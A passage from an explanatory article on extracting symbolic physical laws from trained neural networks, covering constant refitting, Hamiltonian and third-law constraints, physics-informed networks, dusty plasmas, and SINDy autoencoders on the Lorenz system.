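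Cranmer and colleagues reduce this accumulated error with the second fit mentioned earlier. They combine the formulas for the edge and node models into a single equation and refit only its constants to the original data. This fit doesn't use the network, so the network's errors affect the result only if they led the search to the wrong form of equation.

In the solar system study, Lemos and colleagues first learned the masses of the bodies together with a neural edge model, with an average error in the masses of about 9.1 per cent. Symbolic regression on the edge model then gave Newton's law of gravitation. When they replaced the edge model with this formula and refitted the masses and the gravitational constant, the average error fell to about 1.6 per cent. Even before the refit, the formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. A short formula can't reproduce every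 irregularity in a network, so fitting one can remove some of the network's error, though it can also add error of its own.

Tan and colleagues instead keep the whole formula fixed, including its constants, and continue training the parts around it. This works because SymTorch makes the formula a differentiable part of the network, so the training signal can pass through it. If the formula's output is 10 per cent too small, for example, a later layer can learn to enlarge it. For the Lorenz system, retraining the encoder around the fixed equations reduced the test error from 15.65 to 12.66.

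### Wrong constants and wrong forms

Neither method can add a missing term to the formula. Suppose a spring's force at distance r has strength 2(r − 1). If the search returns 1.9(r − 1), a refit changes 1.9 to 2 and the formula is exact. If it returns kr, which leaves out the rest length, no value of k is right. At distances of 1, 2 and 3, the true strengths are 0, 2 and 4, but the least-squares fit, k ≈ 1.14, gives 1.14, 2.29 and 3.43.

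A refit can remove unnecessary terms, though. For example, it could shrink the unwanted 6.07 in the earlier formula for the 1/r² attraction to nearly zero, and researchers could then delete it. A refit can also correct a power of r if the exponent is one of the adjustable constants.

Continued training can hide a wrong formula if the surrounding parts are flexible. A node model could learn to compensate for some of the errors in a fixed edge formula, at least on configurations like those in the training data, so the prediction error would fall even though the formula was still wrong. A low error after continued training is therefore stronger evidence for the formula when the other parts can do little more than rescale or mix its outputs.

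Some recent programs use refitting to test the form itself. *MorphingNet* (2026) starts from a long formula that already fits, and tries to replace pieces of it with shorter ones. After each replacement, the program refits all the remaining constants together. It accepts the change only if the new formula is no longer than the old one and its error is at most 10 per cent above the original formula's error, or below a set tolerance if that is higher. Refitting before checking the error keeps the program from rejecting a correct form just because its constants were initially wrong. The limit is always based on the original formula, so small increases in error can't add up to a large one.

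*SMILE* (2026) also refits the constants after simplifying a formula, then tries to round them to integers, fractions or familiar numbers such as π. Rounding can correct the small errors that refitting leaves, such as 1.998 instead of 2.

These checks can reject a wrong form only if the difference is visible in the data. For example, the logarithm from the shortened spring search stays within about 5 per cent of the true factor at distances between 0.9 and 1.1. If the data were noisy and came only from that range, the logarithm could pass the test after a refit.

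## Which built-in physical laws remove the ambiguity that remains?

A message of the right size can still be a force, an acceleration or some other multiple of the force, because the node model can undo any factor that depends only on the receiver. Researchers can narrow these possibilities by building known physical laws into the network or its training loss. But building in a law that does not apply can distort the result without making the predictions obviously bad.

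### Energy instead of force

In Hamiltonian mechanics, one function H, usually the total energy, determines how everything moves. If particle i has position q_i and momentum p_i, then

dq_i/dt = ∂H/∂p_i

dp_i/dt = −∂H/∂q_i

The second equation gives the force on the particle as the downhill slope of the energy. Cranmer and colleagues built both equations into a variant of their graph network, which they call the flattened Hamiltonian graph network. Earlier networks of this kind computed the energy from high-dimensional encodings of the particles. The flattened version only adds up single numbers:

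H = Σ_i H_self(v_i) + Σ_{i≠j} H_pair(v_i, v_j)

H_self and H_pair are small neural networks with one output each. For particles that attract each other with a 1/r² force, the right answer is H_self = p_i²/2m_i, the kinetic energy, and H_pair = −m_i m_j/2r. The pair energy is divided by 2 because the sum counts every pair twice.

The pair energy takes the place of the message. It is a single number, so it has no components that could cancel each other and needs no sparsity penalty to make it narrow. There is also no node model to undo a change of scale, so doubling the pair energies doubles the forces and makes the predictions wrong.

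Energies also produce equal and opposite forces when the combined pair energy of two particles depends on their positions only through the displacement, as W(q₁ − q₂). The force on particle 1 is then −W′, and the force on particle 2 is +W′, because q₂ enters with a minus sign. One energy has to produce both forces, so for an attraction of strength m₁m₂/r it has to contain both masses, whereas an edge model that computes accelerations can leave out the receiver's mass.

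### Terms that move between the energies

Some freedom remains, because the motion depends only on the derivatives of H. Adding any function of the masses and charges to H_pair changes no derivative with respect to position or momentum, so it has no effect on the predictions. From a network trained on charged particles, Cranmer and colleagues extracted

H_pair ≈ 0.0019q₁q₂/r − 0.0112 − 0.00143q₁ − 0.00112q₁q₂

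Only the first term depends on distance, so only it produces a force. It has the right form, since the simulated potential energy is q₁q₂/r. The other three terms are examples of the freedom just described. The term −0.00143q₁ depends on one particle alone, so it could equally be part of H_self.

Terms that do affect the motion can also move between H_self and H_pair. In a system of four particles, each particle receives three pair energies. If each of these includes p_i²/6m_i, they add up to the full kinetic energy, and H_self can be zero. The predictions are the same, but the formula for the pair energy now contains a momentum term unrelated to the interaction. To discourage this, Cranmer and colleagues penalized the size of H_pair, although the main text of their paper says that the network needs no regularization. This penalty is meant to keep self energies out of the pair energy, not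 to reduce the number of components as the L1 penalty on messages does.

The extracted formula gives mixed evidence about how well this worked. Its two q₁q₂ terms cancel at a distance of about 1.7, close to the median starting distance of 1.67 between particles in a two-dimensional simulation. The interaction energy is therefore small for a typical pair, as a penalty on its size would favour. But the same penalty should have removed the constant −0.0112, which is larger than the interaction term at any distance above 0.17.

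The coefficient 0.0019 is also puzzling, because in the simulation's units it should be 0.5, about 260 times larger. Cranmer and colleagues allow any constant there, but this network can't undo a change of scale. They don't explain the difference, which could come from different units for time or momentum.

They report that they could extract potential energies for all of their problems, but they print only the charge formula. It contains both charges, as did the formula from the 2026 bottleneck network, so it doesn't show whether the Hamiltonian network restores the receiver's mass in the formulas for the attractions. They also couldn't check the pair energy with the kind of R² test they used for messages, because a pair energy may differ from the true one by an arbitrary function of the masses and charges.

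### What the Hamiltonian network gained in accuracy

The Hamiltonian networks' errors ranged from well below to well above those of the L1 networks, although Cranmer and colleagues describe them as comparable. On springs in three dimensions, the Hamiltonian network's error was 0.010, compared with 0.090 for the L1 network, but on charges in three dimensions it was 3.5, compared with 0.94. The Hamiltonian network was the most accurate of the five designs on five of the twelve systems.

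On damped springs in two dimensions, the Hamiltonian network's error was 0.35, only slightly above the L1 network's 0.30. This is odd, because a Hamiltonian that doesn't change with time conserves energy and so shouldn't be able to describe friction. The way the simulation models damping may explain the result. It adds a term proportional to position times velocity to the potential energy, and the slope of this term with respect to position is a drag force. H_self could learn the same term. The second of Hamilton's equations would then include the drag, but the first would be wrong, since velocity would no longer be momentum divided by mass. A training loss that compares only accelerations wouldn't penalize that. If this happened, the network's H is not the energy of the system.

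### Equal and opposite messages

Newton's third law can also be built in directly, by requiring that the message from j to i be minus the message from i to j. A few lines of algebra show what this achieves. Suppose the messages of a force network are

e_ij = c_i f_ij + b_i

where f_ij is the force of j on i. The factor c_i and the offset b_i depend only on fixed properties of the receiver, such as its mass. The built-in law requires e_ij = −e_ji, and the true forces satisfy f_ji = −f_ij, so

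c_i f_ij + b_i = −(c_j f_ji + b_j) = c_j f_ij − b_j

(c_i − c_j) f_ij = −(b_i + b_j)

When the distance between the two particles changes, only the force on the left changes. Both sides must therefore be zero, which gives c_i = c_j and b_i = −b_j. The factor is then the same for every particle that interacts with the others, so the messages are forces in some common unit.

The offset also disappears if there are at least three particles. If b₁ = −b₂ and b₂ = −b₃, then b₁ = b₃. The third pair requires b₁ = −b₃, so all three are zero. This removes the constants at the end of many formulas extracted from the force networks.

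For example, suppose two particles with masses 1 and 4 are a distance of 2 apart and attract each other with a force of m₁m₂/r. The force on each particle is 2, but their accelerations are 2 and 0.5. Because the accelerations aren't equal and opposite, a network with antisymmetric messages can't send them as messages. It has to send the forces, or the same multiple of both, and divide by mass in the node model.

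Newton's second law on its own would not have this effect. Suppose the node model only divides the summed message by a learned number μ_i for each particle:

a_i = (Σ_j e_ij)/μ_i

Without the third law, these numbers are arbitrary, because the network could set them all to 1 and send accelerations as messages, or use any other values and scale the messages to match. With both laws, c_i = μ_i/m_i must be the same for all particles, so the learned numbers are the true masses up to one common factor.

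### Gravity from the solar system

Lemos and colleagues built both laws into their neural network model of the solar system. They took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, all the planets, and the moons more massive than 10¹⁸ kilograms) from NASA's HORIZONS service, at half-hour intervals from January 1980 to January 2013. They trained the network on the first 30 years and validated it on the last three. HORIZONS supplies calculated positions fitted to observations, so these data are cleaner than raw telescope measurements.

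For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, the network computes one message and uses its negative for the opposite direction. It then divides the sum of the messages at each body by that body's learned mass. The network receives only displacements, so the laws it learns can't depend on absolute position. Lemos and colleagues also rotated the whole system at random at every training step so that the network would learn to treat all directions alike. The network takes in the logarithm of the distance and outputs the logarithm of the force's strength, because distances and forces both vary over a huge range.

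Under these assumptions, no direction is special and the displacement is the only direction available. The force must therefore point along the displacement, because any sideways force would single out another direction. This leaves only a single unknown function of the two masses and the distance. The network had to learn that function and the masses at the same time, and its predicted accelerations had an average relative error of about 0.2 per cent on the validation data.

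For the symbolic regression, the researchers used 500 examples from the edge model. The inputs were the learned masses, the displacement and its length, and the operators were addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. PySR tested over a hundred million formulas, and the one with the highest score was

F = −G M₁M₂ r⃗/r³

where r⃗ is the displacement, r its length and G a fitted constant close to the true gravitational constant. The formula contains both masses. The formulas from the 2020 networks for the same kind of force contained only the sender's. The comparison fits the algebra, but it isn't a controlled test, since the two studies also differ in their data, network design and loss. Lemos and colleagues don't compare their result with a network that lacks the third law. As Tan and colleagues note, transformers trained on orbits without such built-in laws have predicted planetary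 motion accurately but failed to recover Newton's law of gravitation.

The errors in the learned masses also follow from the algebra. The third law fixes a body's mass by relating the acceleration it undergoes to the acceleration it causes. A body's own acceleration under gravity doesn't depend on its mass, because the mass in the force cancels when the force is divided by mass. If its pull on other bodies is too weak to detect, the network can therefore assign it almost any mass. Lemos and colleagues found that masses were hard to estimate for Mercury and Venus, which have no moons, and for small moons such as Phoebe, Hyperion and Nereid, which hardly affect their neighbours. On logarithmic scales, the correlation between a body's gravitational influence and its mass error was −0.64. It strengthened to −0.87 after the refit with the formula in place, which removed much of the error that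 had other causes.

Built-in laws reduce the number of solutions that fit the data, but they don't ensure that training finds one. Training was not fully reliable for Lemos and colleagues, who used ten random starting points and restarted any run that stopped with a validation loss above 0.5. Their best runs reached about 0.05.

### The equation in the loss

A physics-informed neural network takes in coordinates such as position x and time t and predicts a quantity such as temperature at that point. Its training loss includes the error on measured points plus a penalty for violating a known differential equation. This equation is therefore a soft constraint, whereas the solar system network can't violate Newton's third law.

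Tan and colleagues tested this approach on three systems, each with only ten training points calculated from the exact solution:

- the temperature of a rod, which follows the heat equation ∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x² with α = 0.2
- a wave on a string, which follows ∂²u/∂t² = c² ∂²u/∂x² with c = 0.67
- a damped oscillator, which follows x″ + 4x′ + 400x = 0

For the first two, the data were random points in the unit square of position and time. The loss also included the starting conditions and the fixed values at the ends, and the network had to learn α or c during training. For the oscillator, the loss contained the constants 4 and 400. Its ten data points covered only the first 36 per cent of the time range, slightly more than one oscillation, but the loss also penalized violations of the differential equation at 30 points over the full range.

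After training, Tan and colleagues sampled each network at 5,000 points and ran symbolic regression on the whole network. The searches took about five minutes each. The table gives the formulas at complexity 13.

| System | Exact solution | Extracted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | sin(πx) e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x) e^(−1.981t) |
| Wave | sin(πx) cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) cos(2.105t) |
| Oscillator | 1.005 e^(−2t) cos(19.900t − 0.100) | e^(−2.000t) cos(19.625t) |

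The heat and wave formulas are exact recoveries, with constants off by less than half a per cent. Dividing the heat formula's decay rate by π² gives α = 0.201, and dividing the wave formula's frequency by π gives c = 0.670. The values the networks learned for use in the loss were slightly less accurate, at 0.196 and 0.666.

The extracted oscillator formula lacks the phase of −0.100. Tan and colleagues count its form as correct, but it gives an initial velocity of −2, whereas the true oscillator starts at rest. The fitted frequency is also 1.4 per cent too low, which partly makes up for the missing phase over the time range of the data. As a solution of the differential equation, the formula corresponds to a stiffness of about 389, although the loss contained the correct value of 400.

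The complexity limit may be responsible. Tan and colleagues count each sine, cosine and exponential as three nodes, so the oscillator formula already uses all 13 nodes. Adding a phase takes two more, a plus sign and a constant, so the form they were looking for didn't fit at the complexity they report.

### How much the differential equation already supplied

In these tests, the law was an input, and the extracted formula is a solution of it. For the heat equation, the differential equation, the initial temperature sin(πx) and the fixed ends determine the solution except for the value of α, so the ten data points were needed only to find α. The factor sin(πx) in the formula was already in the loss, and the exponential decay can be derived by hand. The wave equation is similar, with c as the only unknown.

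For the oscillator, the differential equation alone implies that every solution has the form

x(t) = e^(−2t)(A cos ωt + B sin ωt), with ω = √396 ≈ 19.90

Both the decay rate and the frequency were thus known in advance. A and B, whose true values are 1 and 0.1005, had to be learned from the data. The extracted formula has the correct A, but its B is zero and its frequency differs from the known one.

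In the heat and wave tests, the loss penalized violations of the differential equation only at the coordinates of the ten training points. The network could have violated the equation elsewhere, which made its task harder than a mathematician's. It still came close to the exact solution over the whole square, so checking a few points can be enough for smooth solutions like these. The experiment is therefore good evidence that symbolic regression can turn a well-trained physics-informed network into a formula, but it isn't evidence that the method can find an unknown law.

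It also doesn't measure how much the physics helped symbolic regression. Tan and colleagues found that each physics-informed network predicted much better than an ordinary network of the same size, but they don't report what symbolic regression finds in the ordinary network or from the ten points alone. A direct search of those points might have done well in this case, because the values contained no noise and the formulas are short. They argue that the network's advantage is that it can generate as many additional points as the search needs.

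### When forces aren't equal and opposite

Building in Newton's third law would be a mistake for a dusty plasma, a gas of ions and electrons that also contains tiny charged particles. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, studied particles floating in argon above a flat electrode. Each particle carries a negative charge of about 10,000 electrons, so they repel each other. Ions also stream down past the particles at more than two kilometres per second and leave a wake of positive charge beneath each one.

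The wake makes the forces between particles unequal. If one particle floats higher than another, the lower one is attracted to the upper one's nearby wake, but the upper one is far from the lower one's wake. Newton's third law still holds for the whole system, because the moving ions take up the difference in momentum, but it doesn't hold for the particles alone, which are all that the cameras record.

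Yu and colleagues tracked the particles in three dimensions, 200 times a second, and trained a model on their horizontal motion. They assumed that

acceleration of i = Σ_j f_ij ρ̂_ij + f_i^env − γ_i × velocity of i

Here ρ̂_ij is the horizontal direction from j to i, f_i^env is the effect of the surroundings, and γ_i describes the drag of the gas. Three neural networks learn f_ij, f_i^env and γ_i, and each receives different inputs so that one can't learn another's term. The interaction network receives the horizontal distance between the two particles, their heights, and each particle's average height, which indicates its size because heavier particles float lower. The model has some physics built in: particles interact in pairs, the interactions act along the line between the particles when seen from above, and they don't depend on the pair's position in the horizontal plane. But f_ij and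 f_ji can differ.

The model accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in acceleration on data held back from training. At different heights, the two forces in a pair could differ by a factor of about two, and some forces were attractive, as theory had predicted.

### What a built-in third law would have hidden

A network like that of Lemos and colleagues might have explained much of this motion in the wrong way. As an illustration, suppose two particles both have a mass of 1, and that the horizontal force is 2 on the upper one and 1 on the lower one. Their accelerations are 2 and 1. With equal and opposite messages of size e and learned masses μ, the network needs

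e/μ_upper = 2 and e/μ_lower = 1

It can satisfy both exactly by assigning the lower particle twice the mass of the upper one. Its predictions for this pair would be perfect, but it would have represented unequal forces as unequal masses. Researchers would have little reason to doubt the result, because heavier particles do float lower in this plasma.

Swapping the particles' positions could reveal the mistake, because the inequality between the forces would reverse while the learned masses stayed the same. Other particles would also provide a check, because the ratios for all pairs have to agree with a single mass for each particle. But the mistake would show up as a larger prediction error, which could also come from noise or too little training. A flattened Hamiltonian network would have the same difficulty, because a pair energy that depends on the horizontal displacement and the two heights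 always gives equal and opposite horizontal forces.

Yu and colleagues instead used the third law where they had reason to expect it to hold. When two particles are at the same height, neither is closer to the other's wake, so the forces should be equal and opposite. For one such pair, the learned accelerations depended on distance in the same way but differed by a factor of 2.6. By the algebra above, this factor is the ratio of the two masses.

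They obtained masses for all the particles by fitting the learned interactions at equal height to a known formula, in which the repulsion between charges weakens with distance because the plasma screens it:

f_ij = q_i q_j/(4πε₀ m_i ρ) × (1/ρ + 1/λ) × e^(−ρ/λ)

Here ρ is the horizontal distance, λ is the screening length and ε₀ is a physical constant. The fit can't determine the overall scale of the masses and charges, because dividing all masses by 4 and all charges by 2 gives the same accelerations. The researchers therefore set the average mass of a group of particles to the manufacturer's value of 1.65 nanograms, much as Lemos and colleagues fixed the mass of the Sun.

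The drag coefficients gave a second estimate of each mass, because drag depends on a particle's diameter, and the diameter and density give the mass. The two estimates agreed well, even though they came from separate networks within the model. The agreement from particle to particle is more convincing than the agreement on average, since the manufacturer's value had already set the average for one of the estimates. A model with a false third law would probably have failed this check, because its distorted masses would not have matched those estimated from drag.

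Two results contradicted standard assumptions. The screening length varied by almost a factor of three between pairs and was longer for larger particles, whereas the standard assumption is that it depends only on the plasma. The charge is also assumed to grow as the mass to the power 1/3, but the fitted power ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 across the five experiments and rose with the gas pressure.

To test whether the method itself could have produced these results, Yu and colleagues simulated 15 particles with wakes, a single screening length of 0.8 millimetres and charges that followed the 1/3 rule. The method recovered a power of 0.31. Its screening lengths were about 35 per cent too short, because the formula has no term for the wakes, but they varied only between 0.48 and 0.52 millimetres. Nothing in the simulation suggests that the method would create a threefold variation.

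The study appeared in *PNAS* in 2025 and won the journal's Cozzarelli Prize. Yu and colleagues fitted the constants of an existing formula instead of searching for one, and did so only for particles at equal heights. For particles at different heights, where the forces are unequal, their description of the interaction is still a neural network. Emory University's announcement, *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026), calls the study one of relatively few cases in which researchers have used AI to discover new physical laws, which goes too far in the terms of symbolic distillation.

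## Is a bottleneck of the right size enough outside particle systems?

A bottleneck of the right size recovered the force law in every reported particle test, but two features of those networks helped. The networks add up their messages, which makes the messages linear in the forces. The formula for a message also takes known physical quantities as inputs, such as displacements and masses. In many other problems, the network has to find the variables as well as the law. A bottleneck then fixes the number of variables but not which ones the network uses, and a law that is short in one set of variables can be long in another.

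### Three variables behind ten measurements

Tan and colleagues ran into this difficulty with the Lorenz system. Its three variables change at the rates

ż₁ = σ(z₂ − z₁)

ż₂ = z₁(ρ − z₃) − z₂

ż₃ = z₁z₂ − βz₃

with σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 2.7. The system is chaotic, so two trajectories that start close together soon separate. Both still end up circling the same two-lobed shape, which mathematicians call the attractor.

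The researchers simulated one trajectory of 160,000 steps, then trained the network on the first half and tested it on the second. A fixed random matrix turned the three variables into ten measurements, each a weighted sum of all three. The network had to predict how fast each measurement changed. The linear encoder described earlier reduced the ten measurements to three hidden variables h, a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units computed the rates of change of h, and the encoder's pseudo-inverse converted these into rates for the ten measurements.

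As printed, the decoder also subtracts the encoder's added constant b, which is correct for a position but not for a rate of change. The middle network can compensate by adding b to its output. If it does, anyone who uses its formulas without the decoder has to subtract b first.

After training, Tan and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the middle network. They limited the formulas to addition, subtraction and multiplication, with a complexity of at most 35. The table gives the mean squared errors, including those after they retrained the encoder with the formulas held fixed.

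| Model | Training half | Test half | Share of test variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 8.22 | 8.18 | 0.09% |
| Formulas | 15.52 | 15.65 | 0.18% |
| Formulas, retrained encoder | 12.51 | 12.66 | 0.15% |

The formulas thus account for more than 99.8 per cent of the variance, but they don't look like the Lorenz equations.

### Why mixing makes the equations longer

Any invertible matrix can mix the three hidden variables without changing the predictions, as was true of the messages in the particle networks. Mixing did little harm to the force laws, because both components of a spring's force contain the factor 1 − 1/r, which remains after mixing. It also affected only the edge model's output, since the formula's inputs were real displacements. In the Lorenz test, however, the hidden variables are both the inputs and the outputs of the formulas, and the three equations have no common factor.

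Even a small amount of mixing lengthens the law. Multiplied out, the Lorenz equations have seven terms. If we replace z₁ with w = z₁ + z₂ and leave the other variables alone, they become

ẇ = 18w − 9z₂ − wz₃ + z₂z₃

ż₂ = 28w − 29z₂ − wz₃ + z₂z₃

ż₃ = wz₂ − z₂² − 2.7z₃

which has 11 terms. When the encoder mixes all three variables and adds a constant to each, every equation can contain a constant, three linear terms and six products, or 30 terms in all. As expression trees, the original equations have 5, 7 and 7 nodes. A fully mixed equation takes 49 nodes when multiplied out and about 31 when factored, so it fits under the limit of 35 only in factored form.

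### More than a change of coordinates

Mixing explains why the extracted formulas are long, but not everything in them. One of the three is

ḣ₁ = h₀(−0.34h₁ − 4.46) − (h₁ + 0.53)(0.01h₂² − 16.31) + 8.72h₂

Multiplied out, the three formulas have 26 terms. The first formula is purely quadratic, but the other two contain three cubic terms between them, including h₁h₂². The Lorenz equations have no products of more than two variables, and substituting a weighted sum plus a constant for each variable still gives products of at most two. A linear encoder therefore cannot produce a cubic term, so the formulas only approximate the law.

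Deleting the cubic terms would not make the formulas exact either. We can check this without knowing how the encoder mixed the variables, by adding up how strongly each variable's rate of change depends on that variable itself:

∂ż₁/∂z₁ + ∂ż₂/∂z₂ + ∂ż₃/∂z₃

This sum, the divergence, measures how fast a small cloud of starting points expands or shrinks. A linear change of variables multiplies all volumes by the same factor, so it leaves the divergence unchanged. For the Lorenz system the divergence is −10 − 1 − 2.7 = −13.7 everywhere. For the extracted formulas it is about −10.8 where all three hidden variables are zero, and near that point it rises by about 2.1 for each unit of h₁. The rise comes from quadratic terms, so removing the cubic terms would not eliminate it.

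Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the formulas differ from the Lorenz equations, and attribute the difference to the arbitrary coordinates and the network's imperfect approximation of the dynamics. Elsewhere they write that the method finds coordinates in which the dynamics "take Lorenz form", but these formulas don't support so strong a claim.

The attractor is easier to recover than the equations. A linear map can stretch or tilt the two lobes but can't merge them, and the decoder reverses the stretching. Small errors in the equations quickly change where a trajectory goes, but they often leave the attractor's overall shape almost intact.

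### The formulas did better on new trajectories

The network was more accurate than the formulas on the trajectory used for training and testing. Tan and colleagues then simulated 200 new trajectories from random starting points and compared the predicted paths with the true ones. Both sets of formulas had much lower average errors than the network. The team suggests that the network overfitted to its single trajectory and learned piecewise rules that don't generalise.

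The choice of operators may also explain part of the reversal. A random starting point can lie far from the attractor, where the network had no training data. There, a ReLU network continues in straight lines, while formulas built from additions and multiplications continue as polynomials. The true law is a polynomial, so this choice of operators gave the formulas an advantage. The two comparisons also differ because the table above gives errors in the rates of change at single moments, while the new test follows whole paths, along which errors build up.

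As in the solar system study, the formulas predicted better than the network they came from, but here they were inexact. The result also shows that the second half of one long trajectory is a weak test, because it covers nearly the same region as the first half.

### A sparsity term that doesn't favour zeros

The training loss for the Lorenz network includes a term that Tan and colleagues call a sparsity term:

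L = (mean squared error in ẋ) + 10⁻⁴ × (mean of |h|² + mean of |ḣ|²)

This term penalizes squared length, so unlike an L1 penalty, it doesn't favour zeros. For example, the hidden states (3, 4, 0) and (5, 0, 0) both have a squared length of 25, although the second has more zeros.

The network can also lower this loss term just by rescaling the hidden variables, as it can with the L1 penalty on messages. Most importantly, the loss term depends on the values of the hidden variables, not on how many terms their equations have, so it does not favor the seven-term version of the law over a version with 30.

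### Penalizing the length of the law

Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, put the length of the law into the training loss. Their method combines an autoencoder, a network that compresses measurements into a few hidden variables and reconstructs the measurements from them, with SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics. SINDy starts from a library of candidate terms chosen by the user and writes the rate of change of each variable as a weighted sum of them:

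ż = Θ(z)Ξ

Here Θ(z) lists the values of the candidate terms and Ξ holds their coefficients. With three variables and all products up to third degree, the library has 20 terms, so three equations have 60 coefficients. The training loss has four parts:

L = L_recon + λ₁L_ẋ + λ₂L_ż + λ₃L_reg

L_recon is the squared error in the reconstructed measurements. L_ẋ is the squared error in the measurements' rates of change, and L_ż is the same error for the hidden variables. L_reg is an L1 penalty, the average absolute value of the equations' coefficients. In the Lorenz test λ₂ was zero, which removed its term from the loss.

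All the coefficients start at 1. Every 500 passes through the data, the program permanently deletes those smaller than 0.1. After 10,000 passes, it trains for another 1,000 without the L1 penalty, because the penalty makes the surviving coefficients slightly too small.

The coefficients are adjustable numbers, so training can change them and the encoder together. The penalty therefore favours an encoder whose hidden variables allow a shorter law. In symbolic distillation, by contrast, the search for a formula begins only after training has fixed the hidden variables.

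### What the SINDy autoencoder found

For their Lorenz test, Champion and colleagues simulated trajectories from 2,048 starting points and turned each state into 128 measurements. The measurements were a sum of six fixed patterns, weighted by z₁, z₂, z₃ and their cubes. The model they highlight is

ż₁ = −10.0z₁ − 10.9z₂

ż₂ = −0.9z₂ + 9.6z₁z₃

ż₃ = −7.1 − 2.7z₃ − 3.1z₁z₂

It has seven terms, like the true law, but they seem to be in the wrong places. The second equation has no z₁ term, and the third has an extra constant. A shift of one variable explains both differences. If we write z₃ = ρ + s in the original equations, we get

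ż₂ = −z₁s − z₂

ṡ = z₁z₂ − βs − βρ

One equation has lost a term and the other has gained one, so counting terms can't distinguish the two versions. Champion and colleagues reverse the shift and rescale the variables, which gives

ż₁ = −10.0z₁ + 10.0z₂

ż₂ = 27.7z₁ − 0.9z₂ − 5.5z₁z₃

ż₃ = −2.7z₃ + 5.5z₁z₂

Multiplying all three variables by 5.5 would turn both coefficients of 5.5 into 1. The equations would then have exactly the right form, with the remaining coefficients close to the true values of 10, 28, 1 and 8/3. The shift and rescaling don't mix any variables, so the penalty selected the right axes.

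Tan and colleagues describe their experiment as a re-creation of this benchmark, but their measurements contain no cubes, which their linear decoder couldn't have reproduced. They compare the designs of the two methods but don't report running the SINDy autoencoder on their own data, so it isn't known how much of the difference in results comes from the method. They also count it as an advantage that their search needs no library, although in this test their choice of operators restricted it to polynomials as well.

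### How reliable the penalty on equations is

Champion and colleagues trained ten networks on the same Lorenz data from different random starting weights. Two of the resulting models had seven terms, two had ten, one had 11 and five had 15 or more. The ten-term models had the lowest errors. The highlighted seven-term model left 0.02 per cent of the variance in the measurements' rates of change unexplained, compared with 0.006 per cent for the ten-term model printed in the paper. Choosing the most accurate model would therefore have given the wrong number of terms. They chose the model with the lowest error among those with the fewest terms.

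The ten-term model also produced a two-lobed attractor and predicted trajectories for about as long as the seven-term model, so a correct-looking attractor is weak evidence that a model's equations are correct.

On two other systems, the results depended on how well the library and the data could distinguish between coordinates:

- For a simulated video of a pendulum, five of ten networks found the true equation, z̈ = −sin z. Here the library helped fix the scale. If the hidden variable were twice the angle, the equation would need the sine of half the variable, which was not among the candidates.
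- For a spiral wave in a chemical reaction model, nine of ten networks found a law with two terms. Three of these laws described a linear oscillation and six a nonlinear one, with similar errors, so neither accuracy nor the number of terms could decide between them. The data came from a single starting condition. With only one repeating motion to describe, a flexible encoder can probably bend the coordinates until the motion looks linear.

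The method also needs almost noise-free data, because it relies on accurate rates of change. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) adds a network that separates noise from the signal. *Discovering Latent Response Laws in Forced Physical Systems* (2026) extends the method to systems driven from outside by adding the external input and its products with the hidden variables to the library.

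### Sparse inputs instead of sparse equations

Another approach limits each hidden variable to a small subset of the inputs, with the aim of finding a formula for it in terms of those inputs. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, credit Cranmer and co-authors with introducing this idea in 2021 under the name disentangled sparsity.

Suppose a data set has 100 measured variables and the outcome depends on two quantities, p = x₁x₂ and q = x₃x₄. A network with a two-number bottleneck could pass on p and q, or equally well p + q and p − q. Each hidden variable depends on two inputs in the first case and four in the second, so a penalty on the number of inputs favours p and q. The penalty also makes symbolic regression easier, because it then has to consider two input variables instead of 100.

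This penalty would not have solved the Lorenz problem. Any three of the ten measurements normally determine the other seven, so a network with a flexible decoder could use three measurements as its hidden variables. Each hidden variable would then depend on a single input, which is as sparse as possible. But each measurement is a mixture of all three Lorenz variables, so the law would still have up to 27 terms. Computing each Lorenz variable would generally take three inputs, which would make the penalty larger.

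*Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (2026) applies a related penalty to the connections between hidden variables. It penalizes the absolute values of the derivatives ∂ż_i/∂z_j, so that each variable's rate of change depends on few others. The encoder is frozen during this step, so the penalty doesn't affect the coordinates. Even if the encoder were trainable, the penalty would help little in finding the coordinates of the Lorenz system, where only one of the nine derivatives is zero everywhere (ż₁ doesn't depend on z₃).

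The word "sparse" therefore covers constraints with quite different effects:

| Constraint | What the penalty reduces | What it helps determine | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse messages | Message components in use | Width of the message | How the remaining components mix the force |
| Sparse inputs | Measurements that each hidden variable uses | Which measurements belong together | Any invertible function of each hidden variable |
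| Sparse equations | Terms in the law | Coordinates in which the law is short | Changes of scale and shifts that keep the same number of terms |

### When the hidden variable is a distorted version of the right one

A hidden variable may have no short formula even if it depends on exactly the right inputs. In the invented example, a network could pass on p³, or some irregular function that rises with p, just as the flexible encoder described earlier could pass on x³ instead of x. Such a network doesn't add up its hidden variables, so the argument for linear messages doesn't apply. A bottleneck of one number therefore still leaves an unknown nonlinear function, even though it is the right size.

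Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, found a way to remove that function. Suppose the network computes f(x) = φ(g(x)), where g is the wanted quantity and φ is an unknown invertible function. By the chain rule,

∇f(x) = φ′(g(x)) ∇g(x)

The factor φ′ is a single number at each point, so it changes the gradient's length but not the line along which the gradient points. Patel and Wetzel therefore scale the network's gradients to length 1 and search for a formula whose scaled gradients match them, which they can do without finding φ.

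For a mass on a spring with position x and velocity v, for example, x² + v² is conserved. At x = 3 and v = 4, its gradient is (6, 8), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. If the network instead computed the cube of x² + v², the gradient would be 1,875 times as long but would still scale to (0.6, 0.8). If φ falls as g rises, all the gradients reverse, and the search can match them by putting a minus sign in front of the formula.

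Patel and Wetzel tested the method on Siamese networks, which learn to recognise whether two inputs belong together. For a moving particle, each training example contains two states from one trajectory and a third from another. The network turns each state into a number, and training brings the first two numbers together and pushes the third away. The network is never given the energy as a target, but the energy would work as this number because it stays constant along a trajectory. Any invertible function of the energy would work as well.

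The table shows some of their results.

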